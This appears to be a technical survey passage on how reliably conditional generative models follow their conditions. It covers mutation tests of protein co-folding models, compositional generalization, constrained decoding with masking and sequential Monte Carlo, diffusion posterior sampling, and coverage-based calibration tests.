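A swap test that asks a robot for a different object on the same table is fair even if the request falls outside the model's training, because this is ordinary use, and a language instruction has little purpose if it cannot determine which object the robot selects. Errors are to be expected outside training, but this only partly excuses a model when the instructions are nonsense and have no right response.

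### Proteins with altered binding sites

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose sequence largely determines the shape it folds into. Co-folding models predict the joint structure of a protein and a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. AlphaFold 3, the best known, generates the structure with a diffusion model. It takes the protein's sequence, the ligand's chemical formula and usually an alignment, which is a collection of related sequences from databases. It may also receive templates, which are known structures of similar proteins.

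These extra inputs are largely redundant with the sequence for natural proteins. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, broke this link by mutating the binding site. They replaced every amino acid whose side chain lay within 3.5 ångströms of the ligand (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). One version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove the contacts that hold the ligand. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky, to fill the pocket. A third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

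The first test used CDK2, a protein that binds the small molecule ATP. AlphaFold 3 and three other models still placed ATP in the usual position after 11 of the protein's amino acids were changed to glycine. Filling the pocket changed some predictions, but the models still tended to put ATP in or near the old site, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

In physics simulations, by contrast, the probability of finding ATP bound was 0.61 for the natural protein, 0.42 after the change to glycine, and zero after the other two changes. The glycine version is therefore the weakest evidence against the models, because ATP might still bind to it some of the time.

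CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but three of the four models made similar errors on another protein, MEK1, which was not. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 known complexes, using mutations that removed or blocked what held the ligand in place. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the ligand's pose was unaltered in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the mutation, compared with 78% without mutation.

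Changing the ligand gave mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, so that it could no longer form the bonds that hold it in the pocket. In the simulations, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.06 after two additions. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first addition, while AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. When Masters and colleagues replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel, Chai-1's prediction hardly changed.

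Masters and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's extra inputs, the alignment and templates. A few mutations barely change the results of a database search, so the model receives nearly the same alignment and templates. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) offers a useful comparison because it includes ESMFold, which predicts structure from a single sequence without an alignment.

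Researchers replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage, such as a large polar amino acid in place of a small water-repelling one. They then compared each model's predictions for the altered sequences with its prediction for the original, using the TM-score. The score runs up to 1, and 0.5 or more usually means the same overall fold.

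For single-chain proteins with 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold on average. ESMFold's predictions changed sharply between 20% and 40% replacement. For one protein at 40% replacement, the TM-score was 0.753 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.293 for ESMFold. This fits the redundancy argument, since ESMFold has no second input that could supply the original structure. But the two models also differ in training and architecture, and a changed prediction is not necessarily correct.

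AlphaFold 3 was more responsive in complexes of several chains. When 20% of the amino acids were replaced, about half of the predicted contact surfaces between chains no longer matched the originals. But its confidence fell too slowly. It still averaged 0.62 at that level, above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as the threshold for a trustworthy prediction.

Feldman and colleagues did not make the mutated proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows their structures. Some of the lightly mutated ones may well keep their fold. The more informative test used 15 natural proteins that experiments had shown to switch between folds, with mutations in the regions responsible for the switch. AlphaFold 3's predictions again changed little, and templates cannot be the reason because Feldman and colleagues excluded them from these runs.

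The alignment is still a possible cause, and so are the training data, which consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins. Dropping the alignment would not solve the problem. Feldman and colleagues cite work in which AlphaFold's accuracy fell sharply without it, even for unmutated proteins.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured shape changes after single mutations and found Boltz-2 about as limited as AlphaFold 3, especially for mutations with large effects.

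Boltz-2 can also help pick out molecules that bind to a drug target. In *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)*, Boltz-2 matched or beat compute-intensive physics simulations on one target and did worse than simple docking software on another. It did better when the binders resembled molecules in its training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of all four co-folding methods it compared also depended on similarity to their training data.

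The strongest evidence against memorisation comes from a test on new data. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested co-folding models on ligands that all bind to one enzyme and are unlike those in the models' training sets. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 placed 92% to 94% of them in the right area of the binding site, compared with 83% for docking software. The co-folding models received only the enzyme's sequence, while the docking software received its structure.

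This shows that the models are useful for finding how a new molecule fits a natural protein. It is weak evidence of how they handle mutations, because the enzyme never changed, and a model that had learned where the enzyme's pocket lies would place the molecule in the right area.

Co-folding models were arguably never trained on destroyed binding pockets, and they always have to put the ligand somewhere. That excuses some of the odd placements, but not the high confidence attached to them. It also doesn't help researchers who want to know what a mutation does. Some protein-design methods repeatedly alter a sequence and use the model's prediction to choose the next change, which they can't do if the prediction stays the same whatever the sequence.

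### Combinations that training never showed

Parts of a label can also be redundant with each other. Suppose a training set contains only smiling men with black hair and unsmiling women with blond hair. The label "blond" then predicts "woman" and "unsmiling", and a model could fit the data by treating all three as one property. A request for a smiling blond man would test whether the model had learned them separately.

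Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, studied when models can recombine attributes in this way. They trained models on some of the possible combinations, asked them to generate the rest, and used classifiers to check each attribute of the generated pictures. Most of the controlled tests used simple drawn shapes with three attributes, each with two possible values. They repeated the main comparisons on photographs of faces and on videos.

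A diffusion transformer trained with exact values for every attribute, such as the precise hue, learned to generate all the unseen combinations. With coarse labels, such as "red" in place of the hue, it failed on some combinations. It failed on several when each attribute's label was left out 10% of the time during training, even though the test requests were complete. With three attributes, that rate leaves 27% of the training examples missing at least one label. The model did worst when labels were both coarse and sometimes missing, and text labels gave the same pattern.

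A likely reason is that a model learns to guess unlabelled attributes from the labels it has. If "man" is missing from an example labelled "black hair", the model does best by learning that black hair goes with men. That association holds in the training data but is wrong when a request asks for one without the other. Text-to-image models face the same problem because real captions are coarse and incomplete. But they also see far more combinations of attributes, which should make the attributes easier to tell apart.

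The form of the output also mattered. MaskGIT, which generates a picture by choosing from a fixed set of image tokens, was much worse at recombining attributes than the diffusion transformer. Farid and colleagues closed most of the gap by having a similar model predict continuous values. Adding a training objective with continuous targets to MaskGIT itself recovered part of the ability.

### Judging samples without reference data

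When nobody has photographed or measured a combination of attributes, there are no real examples to compare with the generated ones. Prompt-matching scores measure whether a sample shows the requested attributes, but a picture may show them and still look nothing like a real one. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for each sample that uses only the training data.

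An image-recognition network first turns the sample into a list of numbers, $y$. The score then adds a realism term and a faithfulness term, and lower is better:

$$T(y) = R(y) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k(y)$$

The realism term $R$ measures how far $y$ lies from the average of all real training samples, allowing for how much real samples vary in each direction. For each of the $K$ requested attributes, $F_k$ comes from the margin

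$$M_k = d_k(y; \text{requested value}) - \min_{\text{other values}} d_k(y; \text{other value})$$

where $d_k$ is the squared distance to the average real sample with that value, again allowing for variation. A negative margin means that the sample is closer to the requested value than to any other. The method rescales $R$ and the margins by their typical size among real samples so that they can be added.

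For example, suppose one number measures smiling, with real smiling faces averaging 1, real unsmiling faces averaging −1, and a variance of 0.25 within each group. A generated face at 0.6 has a squared distance, divided by the variance, of 0.64 from the smiling average and 10.24 from the unsmiling average, so its margin is 0.64 − 10.24 = −9.6. An exaggerated grin at 3 has a margin of −48, which scores better because it is lower. The realism term penalizes this grin because 3 is far from all the real faces.

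Demirel and colleagues prove that no score based only on the observed combinations of attributes can guarantee that a sample is right for a missing combination. Suppose silencing a gene enlarges three types of cell but kills a fourth. If the training data don't show the fourth type with the gene silenced, a picture of enlarged cells of that type would score well but be wrong. Comparisons for single attributes are still possible if the data contain one reference combination and, for every attribute, examples that differ from it only in that attribute.

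The test of the score used faces with four yes-or-no attributes, with training on only five of the 16 combinations. Between 55% and 59% of the generated faces scored within the normal range for real ones. Keeping only those gave a set that was 39% to 44% closer to real faces than a random selection of the same size, by a measure similar to FID. Real faces with the 11 combinations left out of training were used only for this check.

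On microscope images of cells, the gain was about the same, but only 4% to 6% of the samples passed. The score also ranked the conditions by difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 between a condition's average score and its distance from real data. A user could therefore see which requests the model handles badly. But discarding most of the samples probably makes the remaining ones less varied, because samples near the average score higher.

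Measurements of cell shape and texture, which don't depend on an image-recognition network, showed that the selection removed 18% to 29% of the excess distance from real cells for unseen conditions, compared with 50% to 83% for conditions the model had seen in training.

Demirel and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate the score from the diffusion model's internal states, so that a program can stop unpromising samples early. On the faces, scoring a third of the way through sampling improved closeness to real faces by 33% and saved two thirds of the denoising work on the rejected samples.

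## Can a model be made to satisfy a condition every time?

Discarding low-scoring samples, as Demirel and colleagues did with generated faces, makes bad outputs rarer. If a program can check the condition exactly, a system can release only outputs that pass. Programs can check exactly whether computer code parses, whether data follows a fixed format and whether an essay avoids certain words. There is no exact check for whether a picture shows "three pink pigs", because the program that counts the pigs also makes mistakes.

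Even with an exact check, the simplest method can take extremely long, and the fastest one changes how often each valid output appears.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws complete outputs from the model until one satisfies the condition, then returns that one. Valid outputs keep their relative probabilities, so the method samples exactly from the model's distribution given that the condition holds.

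Sampling until an output meets the condition takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, where $Z$ is the probability that a single output meets it (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*). That is ten attempts if one output in ten passes, and a million if one in a million does. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) adds that there is no upper limit on the attempts a particular run may need. When one output in ten passes, about one run in 200 needs more than 50 attempts.

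### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling wastes computation because it checks only finished outputs, although many go wrong early. Suppose a text needs 20 sentences that each meet some requirement, and the model gets each sentence right half the time, independently of the others. Only about one text in a million passes.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) works on a group of partial samples, called particles. It extends each particle a little, weights it by how well it is doing, and then draws a new group from the old one in proportion to the weights, so promising particles tend to be copied and poor ones dropped. In the example, about 50 of the 100 particles survive each sentence, and copying brings the group back to 100. The run writes 2,000 sentences and ends with about 50 valid texts. Rejection sampling would write about two million sentences for one valid text, even if it abandoned each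 attempt at the first bad sentence.

The saving comes at the price of variety. Two of the finished texts, picked at random, have about a one-in-three chance of descending from the same opening sentence. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) explains that programs therefore resample only when the weights have become too uneven. The usual test is the effective sample size,

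$$\hat N = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of particle $i$. Four equal weights give 4, and one positive weight with three zeros gives 1. Loula and colleagues suggest resampling when the value drops below about a third of the number of particles.

The copies require little extra computation in a language model. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) applied the method to steering these models, letting particles that begin with the same text share the network's stored computations for that text.

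SMC works best when the weight of a partial sample predicts how it will turn out. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines the ideal weight as the average score of the finished text over everything the model might write next. Nobody can compute that in general, so developers use hints. If a learner needs a sentence with a particular grammatical construction, the program can favour partial sentences that already contain words typical of that construction. A poor hint makes the run less efficient, but it does not change the distribution the samples approach as the number of particles grows.

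### Grammar-constrained decoding

A language model can also avoid failures by never choosing a token that would cause one. A grammar here is a set of exact rules for valid output, such as the syntax of SQL (a database query language) or JSON (a common text format for data). Before each token, a program uses the grammar to work out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest to add up to one.

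Masking is fast enough for everyday use, and commercial services such as OpenAI's offer it. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured an 8% slowdown for Llama-3.1-8B.

Ordinary masking does not guarantee a valid output. It permits a token if any valid ending exists, however long, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit. In tests with a limit of 128 tokens, about 95% of the JSON outputs were valid. Dang and colleagues fixed this by working backwards from the limit. Their program computes whether a valid ending still fits in the remaining tokens from each state of the grammar, and the mask blocks every token that leads to a state where none fits. All outputs were then valid, with a 10% slowdown. The method only works for rules that can be written as a finite automaton, which is a fixed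 list of states and the permitted moves between them.

A valid output can still be wrong. On a task that required calling the right software function with the right arguments, every call had the correct form, but the best version of the method, with 16 particles, got 71.6% of the calls right.

### How masking distorts the distribution

Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10%. It reaches a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Of 1,000 unrestricted outputs, 900 start with A, and 9 of those are valid. The other 100 start with B, and 90 are valid. About 9% of valid outputs therefore start with A. Rejection sampling reproduces this proportion but needs about ten attempts per valid output.

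Masking produces outputs that start with A 90% of the time. Both first tokens can lead to a valid ending, so the mask doesn't affect the first choice. Once the model has chosen A, the mask allows only the rare valid endings.

In general, if $\alpha_t$ is the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step $t$, masking produces a valid output $x$ with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

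If the second token determines whether the example's ending is valid, $\alpha_2$ is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking multiplies the probability of each valid output that starts with A by 100, and of each one that starts with B by only 1.1. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) also argues that masking amplifies improbable outputs, because the model keeps an opening even if its most probable continuations are errors.

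*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, 17 in all. A model that picks digits at random should produce each of these strings 1/17 of the time, but with masking it produces 00000 half the time.

The distortion builds up over a long output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that each step adds to it when the permitted tokens had little probability before the constraint. This is likely when the grammar requires a bracket but the model would normally open with a sentence of explanation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large language model by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check.

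### Correcting the distortion

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that a valid ending will follow it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes this chance as $h$, which gives

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far, valid}) = p(v \mid \text{text so far})\, \frac{h(\text{text so far} + v)}{h(\text{text so far})}$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.099 at the start and 0.01 after A, so the corrected probability of A is $0.9 \times 0.01 / 0.099$, or about 9%. Computing $h$ exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, so the published corrections estimate it.

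Özgü and colleagues train a small model for each grammar to predict whether an output will be valid, based on the next token and the state of the parser, the program that tracks the grammar. They train it on 1,000 unrestricted outputs, each labeled valid or invalid. During generation, the prediction rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens. The mask still blocks the others, so a bad prediction can't produce an invalid output.

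They compared the result with the true distribution by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Across 14 small grammars for logical formulas, the average divergence fell from 0.165 with masking to 0.038 with the simpler of their two main versions. That version took 2.5 seconds per output on average, compared with 3.0 for masking alone, probably because the correction steers the model away from long forced endings. The evidence is weaker for SQL queries, where the same version came closer to the true distribution than masking on three of four queries and did worse on the fourth.

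An earlier method, ASAp, records dead ends as it samples and steers later samples away from them. It took 16.6 seconds per output on the formulas, and about 84 minutes for a single query on the full SQL grammar. Its average divergence was 0.351, worse than masking, but this is not a fair test of its accuracy because ASAp approaches the true distribution only as samples accumulate, and Özgü and colleagues had to stop it at 100 samples per grammar.

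Dang and colleagues estimate $h$ with a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model that they train to imitate the language model. A program can calculate this simpler model's chance of reaching a valid ending directly. Generation takes 3 to 10 times as long as without constraints, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

SMC can correct masking without any estimate of $h$. It samples particles from the masked model and weights each one by the product of its $\alpha_t$, which exactly cancels the distortion in the formula for $q(x)$. In the example, ten particles would on average include nine that start with A, with a weight of 0.01 each, and one that starts with B, with a weight of 0.9. A's share of the total weight is then 0.09 out of 0.99, the correct 9%.

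A single group of particles often differs from the average, though. About a third of the time, all ten particles start with A, so weighting them cannot produce an output that starts with B. Averaged over many runs, an output picked from ten weighted particles would start with A about 39% of the time. With 50 particles, this falls to 11%.

Loula and colleagues tested SMC with ten particles on four tasks, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the data-science task and 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the other three. Besides the grammar, each task had another check that is too slow to run on every possible next token. They scored molecules on a standard measure of how drug-like they are, and the other tasks by the share of correct answers.

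| Task | Further check | Plain model | Masking | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal of a block-stacking plan | Run the plan and compare the result | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Design a drug-like molecule | Validate the partial formula | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Write data-science code | Run it on a test case | 0.213 | not used | 0.407 |
| Write an SQL query | Match columns to tables | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

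Most of the gain comes from the further checks, which give SMC information that the masked model lacks. On the first task, the check uses the correct plan. The effect of undoing the distortion is clearest on SQL, where reweighting alone raised accuracy from 0.559 to 0.597. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest and suggest that masking may distort code less than it distorts ordinary prose.

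They also compared SMC with importance sampling, which weights finished outputs once at the end. The number of particles that importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the true and masked distributions. By that rule, one choice like the one between A and B needs about 6 particles, and an output with ten such choices needs about 64 million. On three of the four tasks, SMC with a tenth of the particles did at least as well as importance sampling. The further checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but using ten particles also means generating ten outputs to get one.

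*GrammarRL* (2026) instead changes the model by training it with the mask switched on, rewarding good complete outputs and penalising drift too far from the original model. This should teach the network to avoid openings that masking later turns into poor outputs. But training favours high rewards, so the trained model may not reproduce the original distribution over valid outputs.

### Diffusion posterior sampling

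When the condition is a measurement, the output doesn't have to match it exactly, because the measurement includes noise. A scanner or telescope records $y = \mathcal{A}(x_0) + \text{noise}$, where $x_0$ is the true picture and $\mathcal{A}$ is a known function that gives what the instrument would record without noise. The aim is to sample from the posterior, the distribution of pictures given the measurement, which favours pictures that are plausible and fit the data.

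Rejection sampling is impractical here because almost no random picture fits a detailed measurement. *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods*, a survey by Janati, Durmus and colleagues (2025), describes methods that steer an unconditional diffusion model towards the measurement without further training. By Bayes' rule, the sampler only has to estimate $\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$, the direction in which to change the noisy picture $x_t$ so that it fits the measurement $y$ better.

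Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), from Chung and colleagues, estimates it at every denoising step:

1. The network estimates the clean picture, $\hat x_0$, from the noisy one.
2. The program computes the measurement that this estimate would produce, $\mathcal{A}(\hat x_0)$, and compares it with the real one.
3. It works out, by differentiating through the network, how to change the noisy picture so that the mismatch shrinks, and moves the picture that way.

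If the measurement noise has standard deviation $s$, the correction is

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t) \approx -\frac{1}{2s^2}\, \nabla_{x_t} \big\lVert y - \mathcal{A}(\hat x_0(x_t)) \big\rVert^2$$

The first step is the approximation. Many clean pictures could have led to the same noisy one, and the true $p(y \mid x_t)$ averages the fit over all of them, whereas DPS computes the fit only for their mean.

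Suppose, for example, that the clean value is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the instrument measures it directly with an error variance of 0.1. Halfway through sampling, with $a_t^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$ both 0.5, the clean value has a variance of 0.5 given the noisy one. The measurement should therefore scatter around the estimate with a variance of 0.6. DPS treats the estimate as exact and so assumes a variance of 0.1, which makes its correction six times too strong. Near the end, at $\sigma_t^2 = 0.01$, the correction is only 10% too strong.

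Many methods multiply the correction by an adjustable weight, which can fix its average size but not a wrong direction. Suppose the clean value is either −1 or 1 and the instrument records only its square. Both values produce a reading of 1, so that reading gives no reason to change the sample. But DPS predicts the reading from the mean of the possible clean values. Early in sampling that mean is close to 0, so the predicted reading is also near 0, and DPS makes a correction anyway.

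### Replacing the single estimate

In *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion*, Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026) list DPS among the heuristic approximations with no general guarantee of accuracy. Other methods approximate the distribution of possible pictures with a Gaussian around their mean. This would be exact in the one-number example if the Gaussian's variance were right, but real pictures rarely follow a Gaussian.

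At every denoising step, Chang and colleagues' method uses Langevin dynamics to draw a set of clean pictures that are plausible given both the noisy picture and the measurement. The average of these pictures goes into the formula for the conditional score. They prove a bound on the error that holds even when the possible pictures fall into separate groups. The bound gets worse if the diffusion model is inaccurate or if the measurement is unlikely under the model. The method also has to run a sampling loop inside each denoising step.

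*Solving Inverse Problems via Diffusion-Based Priors*, by Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), applies sequential Monte Carlo to pictures. The method denoises a group of noisy pictures together. Each picture moves under the diffusion model's score and a pull towards the measurement, and it carries a weight that corrects for errors in these moves. The program copies pictures with high weights and drops those with low ones. Chen and colleagues show that the accuracy of the learned score and the number of pictures in the group limit the remaining error. On photographs of faces and on ImageNet, the method reconstructed pictures more accurately than existing diffusion methods.

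These bounds concern idealised samplers. Whether a real one is calibrated takes direct tests.

### Generate, check and revise

Even an imperfect checker can improve the pictures a system makes from a prompt. Drawing independent pictures and keeping the first that passes is rejection sampling with a faulty check. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got about 4% of the ten-element prompts in GenEval 2 fully right, and at that rate it would need about 25 attempts on average to make a correct picture.

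Errors in the checker do the most harm on prompts the model rarely satisfies. Suppose 40 of 1,000 pictures are correct, and the checker passes all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones. It would accept 48 wrong pictures, so more than half of the accepted pictures would be wrong.

Some systems use the checker's findings to decide what to try next. In *RAISE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model turns the prompt into a checklist of requirements. Each round produces eight pictures. The first two rounds use new starting noise and rewritten prompts, and later rounds also edit the best picture so far. After each round, the vision-language model checks the round's best picture against the list, with help from an object detector and a depth estimator. The process stops when the main requirements are met, or after four rounds.

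With FLUX.1 dev as the image model, RAISE increased the score on the original GenEval from 0.67 to 0.94, with an average of 18.6 generated pictures and 7.3 calls to the vision-language model per prompt. Generating 32 pictures from different noise and picking the best scored 0.85. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied, often tricky prompts, RAISE increased the average VQAScore from 0.778 to 0.885.

The GenEval figure needs caution because the test has drifted from human judgement. Prompt rewriting alone may also explain much of the gain, since people had accepted nearly all of the single pictures FLUX.1 dev made from rewritten prompts.

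*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) never changes the checklist once it is written, so a mistake about one picture cannot alter the requirements for the next. It marks each item as satisfied, violated or uncertain, mostly using specialised vision tools. It usually edits the picture to fix a wrong colour and generates a new one to fix a wrong position. It returns the first picture that passes every item.

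The systems were compared on GenEval 2, with FLUX.2-Klein-9B as the image model and at most 32 runs of the image generator or editor per prompt. The score is Soft-TIFA's geometric mean.

| Method | Score | Image-model runs | Vision-language model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 34.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Best of 32 pictures | 41.6 | 32 | separate scorer |
| RAISE | 52.2 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 13.6 | 2.5 |

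EPIC's score of 71.5 can't be read as the percentage of its pictures that were fully right, because the same measure was well above the share that people accepted when Kamath and colleagues tested Gemini. Part of the gain again comes from rewriting prompts, since EPIC scored 59.7 without it. When EPIC chose at random between editing and redrawing, it still scored 65.9.

The advantage mostly disappeared on other tests. On 600 prompts in more natural language, EPIC scored 83.3 and a single picture scored 81.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. RAISE scored 85.2. In a blind comparison on DrawBench, people showed no significant preference between EPIC's pictures and those of any other method, for either quality or match to the prompt. EPIC's checklist closely fits GenEval 2's template prompts, but on DrawBench it left out or garbled part of the prompt about a quarter of the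 time.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed 1,000 of the checker's decisions. When the checker marked an item as satisfied, it was right 91.7% of the time, but it recognised only 61.8% of the items that were satisfied. These misses waste runs on pictures that were already correct. When the budget runs out, EPIC returns its best picture, even though that picture failed the check.

Checking can also begin before the picture is finished. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), pauses at regular denoising steps and decodes the current estimate of the clean picture, the same estimate that DPS compares with a measurement. A vision-language model lists what is missing and what doesn't belong. The sampler adds some noise back and denoises again, with guidance towards what is missing and away from what doesn't belong. Correcting early avoids a full redraw, but the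 vision-language model has to judge a blurry, unfinished picture.

### What each method guarantees and costs

| Method | Does every output satisfy the condition? | Is the distribution right? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Yes, with an exact check | Yes | $1/Z$ complete attempts on average |
| Masking | Almost always, for form only | No | About 8% more time |
| Masking within a token limit | Yes, for form only | No | About 10% more time |
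| Masking with a learned correction | As for masking | Closer | Training for each grammar, then about the speed of masking |
| Masking with SMC | As for masking | Closer with more particles | One output per particle |
| DPS | No, it only improves the fit | No | A gradient through the network at every step |
| Monte Carlo and ensemble samplers | No, they only improve the fit | Closer with more computation | An inner sampling loop, or many pictures at once |
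| RAISE and EPIC | No | No | About 14 to 20 image-model runs and 3 to 9 calls per prompt |

Masking within a token limit is the sensible default when another program has to read the output and any good answer will do. The distortion from masking is a bigger problem when the relative frequencies of the outputs matter, as in a sample of plausible queries for testing a database. Rejection sampling is better in that case if the model's outputs meet the condition often enough. When one in ten passes, it takes no more computation than SMC with ten particles.

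## Do the samples show the right amount of uncertainty?

Most of the diffusion samplers and conditional models tested on scientific data produce samples that are too alike, so the truth falls outside their range more often than it should. The best weather models do much better. Language models do badly even when the prompt specifies the distribution they should draw from.

Samples that vary too little are misleading, because ten reconstructions of a scan may all show the same shadow even when the scan data don't settle whether it is there.

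### Coverage

Coverage is the usual check on calibration when nobody knows the true conditional distribution. If a model gives a region 68% probability, the true value should fall in that region 68% of the time, and the same should hold at every other percentage. Suppose a model's samples of tomorrow's temperature follow a normal distribution, so the 68% region is everything within one standard deviation of the mean. That region will contain the true temperature only 38% of the time if the spread is half what it should be, and 95% of the time if the spread is double.

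Nobody can run this check on a single measurement, because one patient has only one anatomy. A dataset typically has one true signal per measurement (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026, *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*), so testers average the results over many measurements, which can hide a serious fault.

Suppose a quantity $x$ has a standard normal distribution, and an instrument reports $y$, which is $x$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Given the reading, $x$ has mean $y/2$ and variance 1/2. A model that ignores the reading and always samples from the standard normal still passes a coverage check, because its 68% region always runs from −1 to 1 and 68% of all true values lie there.

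It passes because its errors at different readings cancel. The region contains the truth 84% of the time when the reading is 0 but only 24% of the time when the reading is 3.

Many other wrong models pass too. If a model centres its samples on $wy$, it has perfect average coverage whenever its variance is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\left(\frac{1}{2} - w\right)^2$$

At $w = 0$ the model ignores the reading, and at $w = 1$ it takes the reading at face value. Both pass the coverage test with a variance of 1, although only $w = 1/2$ is right. Remy and colleagues give the general formula for tests based on the smallest region that holds a given probability. When they trained a model in eight dimensions to minimise this kind of coverage error, its mean was biased and its spread was too wide, but its coverage error did not distinguish it from a model that had learned the true distribution.

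### Testing coverage with samples alone

Finding the smallest region that holds 68% of the probability requires the model's probability density, which diffusion models don't readily provide. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, proposed a test that needs only samples. They called it TARP, for tests of accuracy with random points. It works as follows:

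1. Take a measurement whose true signal is known, and choose a reference point somewhere in the space of possible signals.
2. Draw samples from the model for that measurement.
3. Count the share of the samples that lie closer to the reference point than the truth does.
4. Repeat for many measurements and look at how these shares are distributed.

If the model is correct, the truth is one more draw from the same distribution as the samples. It is then equally likely to rank anywhere from nearest to farthest from the reference point, so over many test cases, the shares of samples closer to the reference point than the truth spread evenly from 0 to 1. Plotting the fraction of shares below each level $\alpha$ against $\alpha$ then gives a diagonal line.

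A curve below the diagonal means the samples are too narrow, and one above it means they are too broad, according to *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026). The curve for the paper's model, which infers properties of exploding stars, stayed close to the diagonal. This way of reading the plot works when the reference points lie near the middle of the samples. If they lie far to one side and the samples are too narrow, the true value falls beyond all the samples about as often on the side nearer the reference point as on the farther side, and the curve crosses the diagonal.

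The choice of reference point also matters because a model that ignores the reading still passes when the point is fixed, an exception Lemos and colleagues state. The same model fails if the reference point is the reading. For a reading of 3, a typical true value is 1.5, and only 7% of this model's samples lie closer to 3 than 1.5 does. For a correct model, about half would.

Errors can still cancel when the reference points depend on the measurement. Suppose two measurements are equally common, and the regions that should contain the truth half the time do so 70% of the time for one measurement and 30% for the other. The average is 50%, as it should be, so the error is hidden. Remy and colleagues expose it by mixing two ways of choosing reference points. If the second way gives 60% and 40%, its average is also 50%, but using the first way for the first measurement and the second way for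 the second gives an average of 55%.

### Training with the test

Remy and colleagues turned this into a training objective in November 2026. Call a way of assigning a reference point to every measurement a rule, $\psi$, and let $F_\psi(\alpha)$ be the fraction of shares at or below $\alpha$ under that rule. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\psi \int_0^1 \big(F_\psi(\alpha) - \alpha\big)^2\, d\alpha$$

The program computes the squared gap for each rule separately and then averages the results, because pooling all the shares first would let errors under different rules cancel. To build a rule, it starts from a rough reconstruction of each signal and shifts it by a random amount. It also randomly splits the set of measurements in two and uses a different shift for each part, which produces the mixing described above.

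The integral has a closed form that depends only on the sorted shares. Four evenly spaced shares (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a loss of about 0.005. If the truth lies farther out than every sample in all four cases, each share is 1 and the loss is 0.33. Counting samples gives no gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation of the count and backpropagates through the whole sampler to update the network.

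Remy and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the distributions, the loss is zero only when the model equals the true conditional distribution for almost every measurement. The proof does not establish whether training reaches zero loss.

The same caveat applies to the main alternative, strictly proper scoring rules such as the energy score, which penalises the distance from the samples to the truth and rewards the distance between samples. When the output is a single number, the energy score becomes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The true distribution minimises both on average, but in a simple Gaussian case where the mean was still biased, the energy score was much flatter than the new loss in the direction that corrects the spread.

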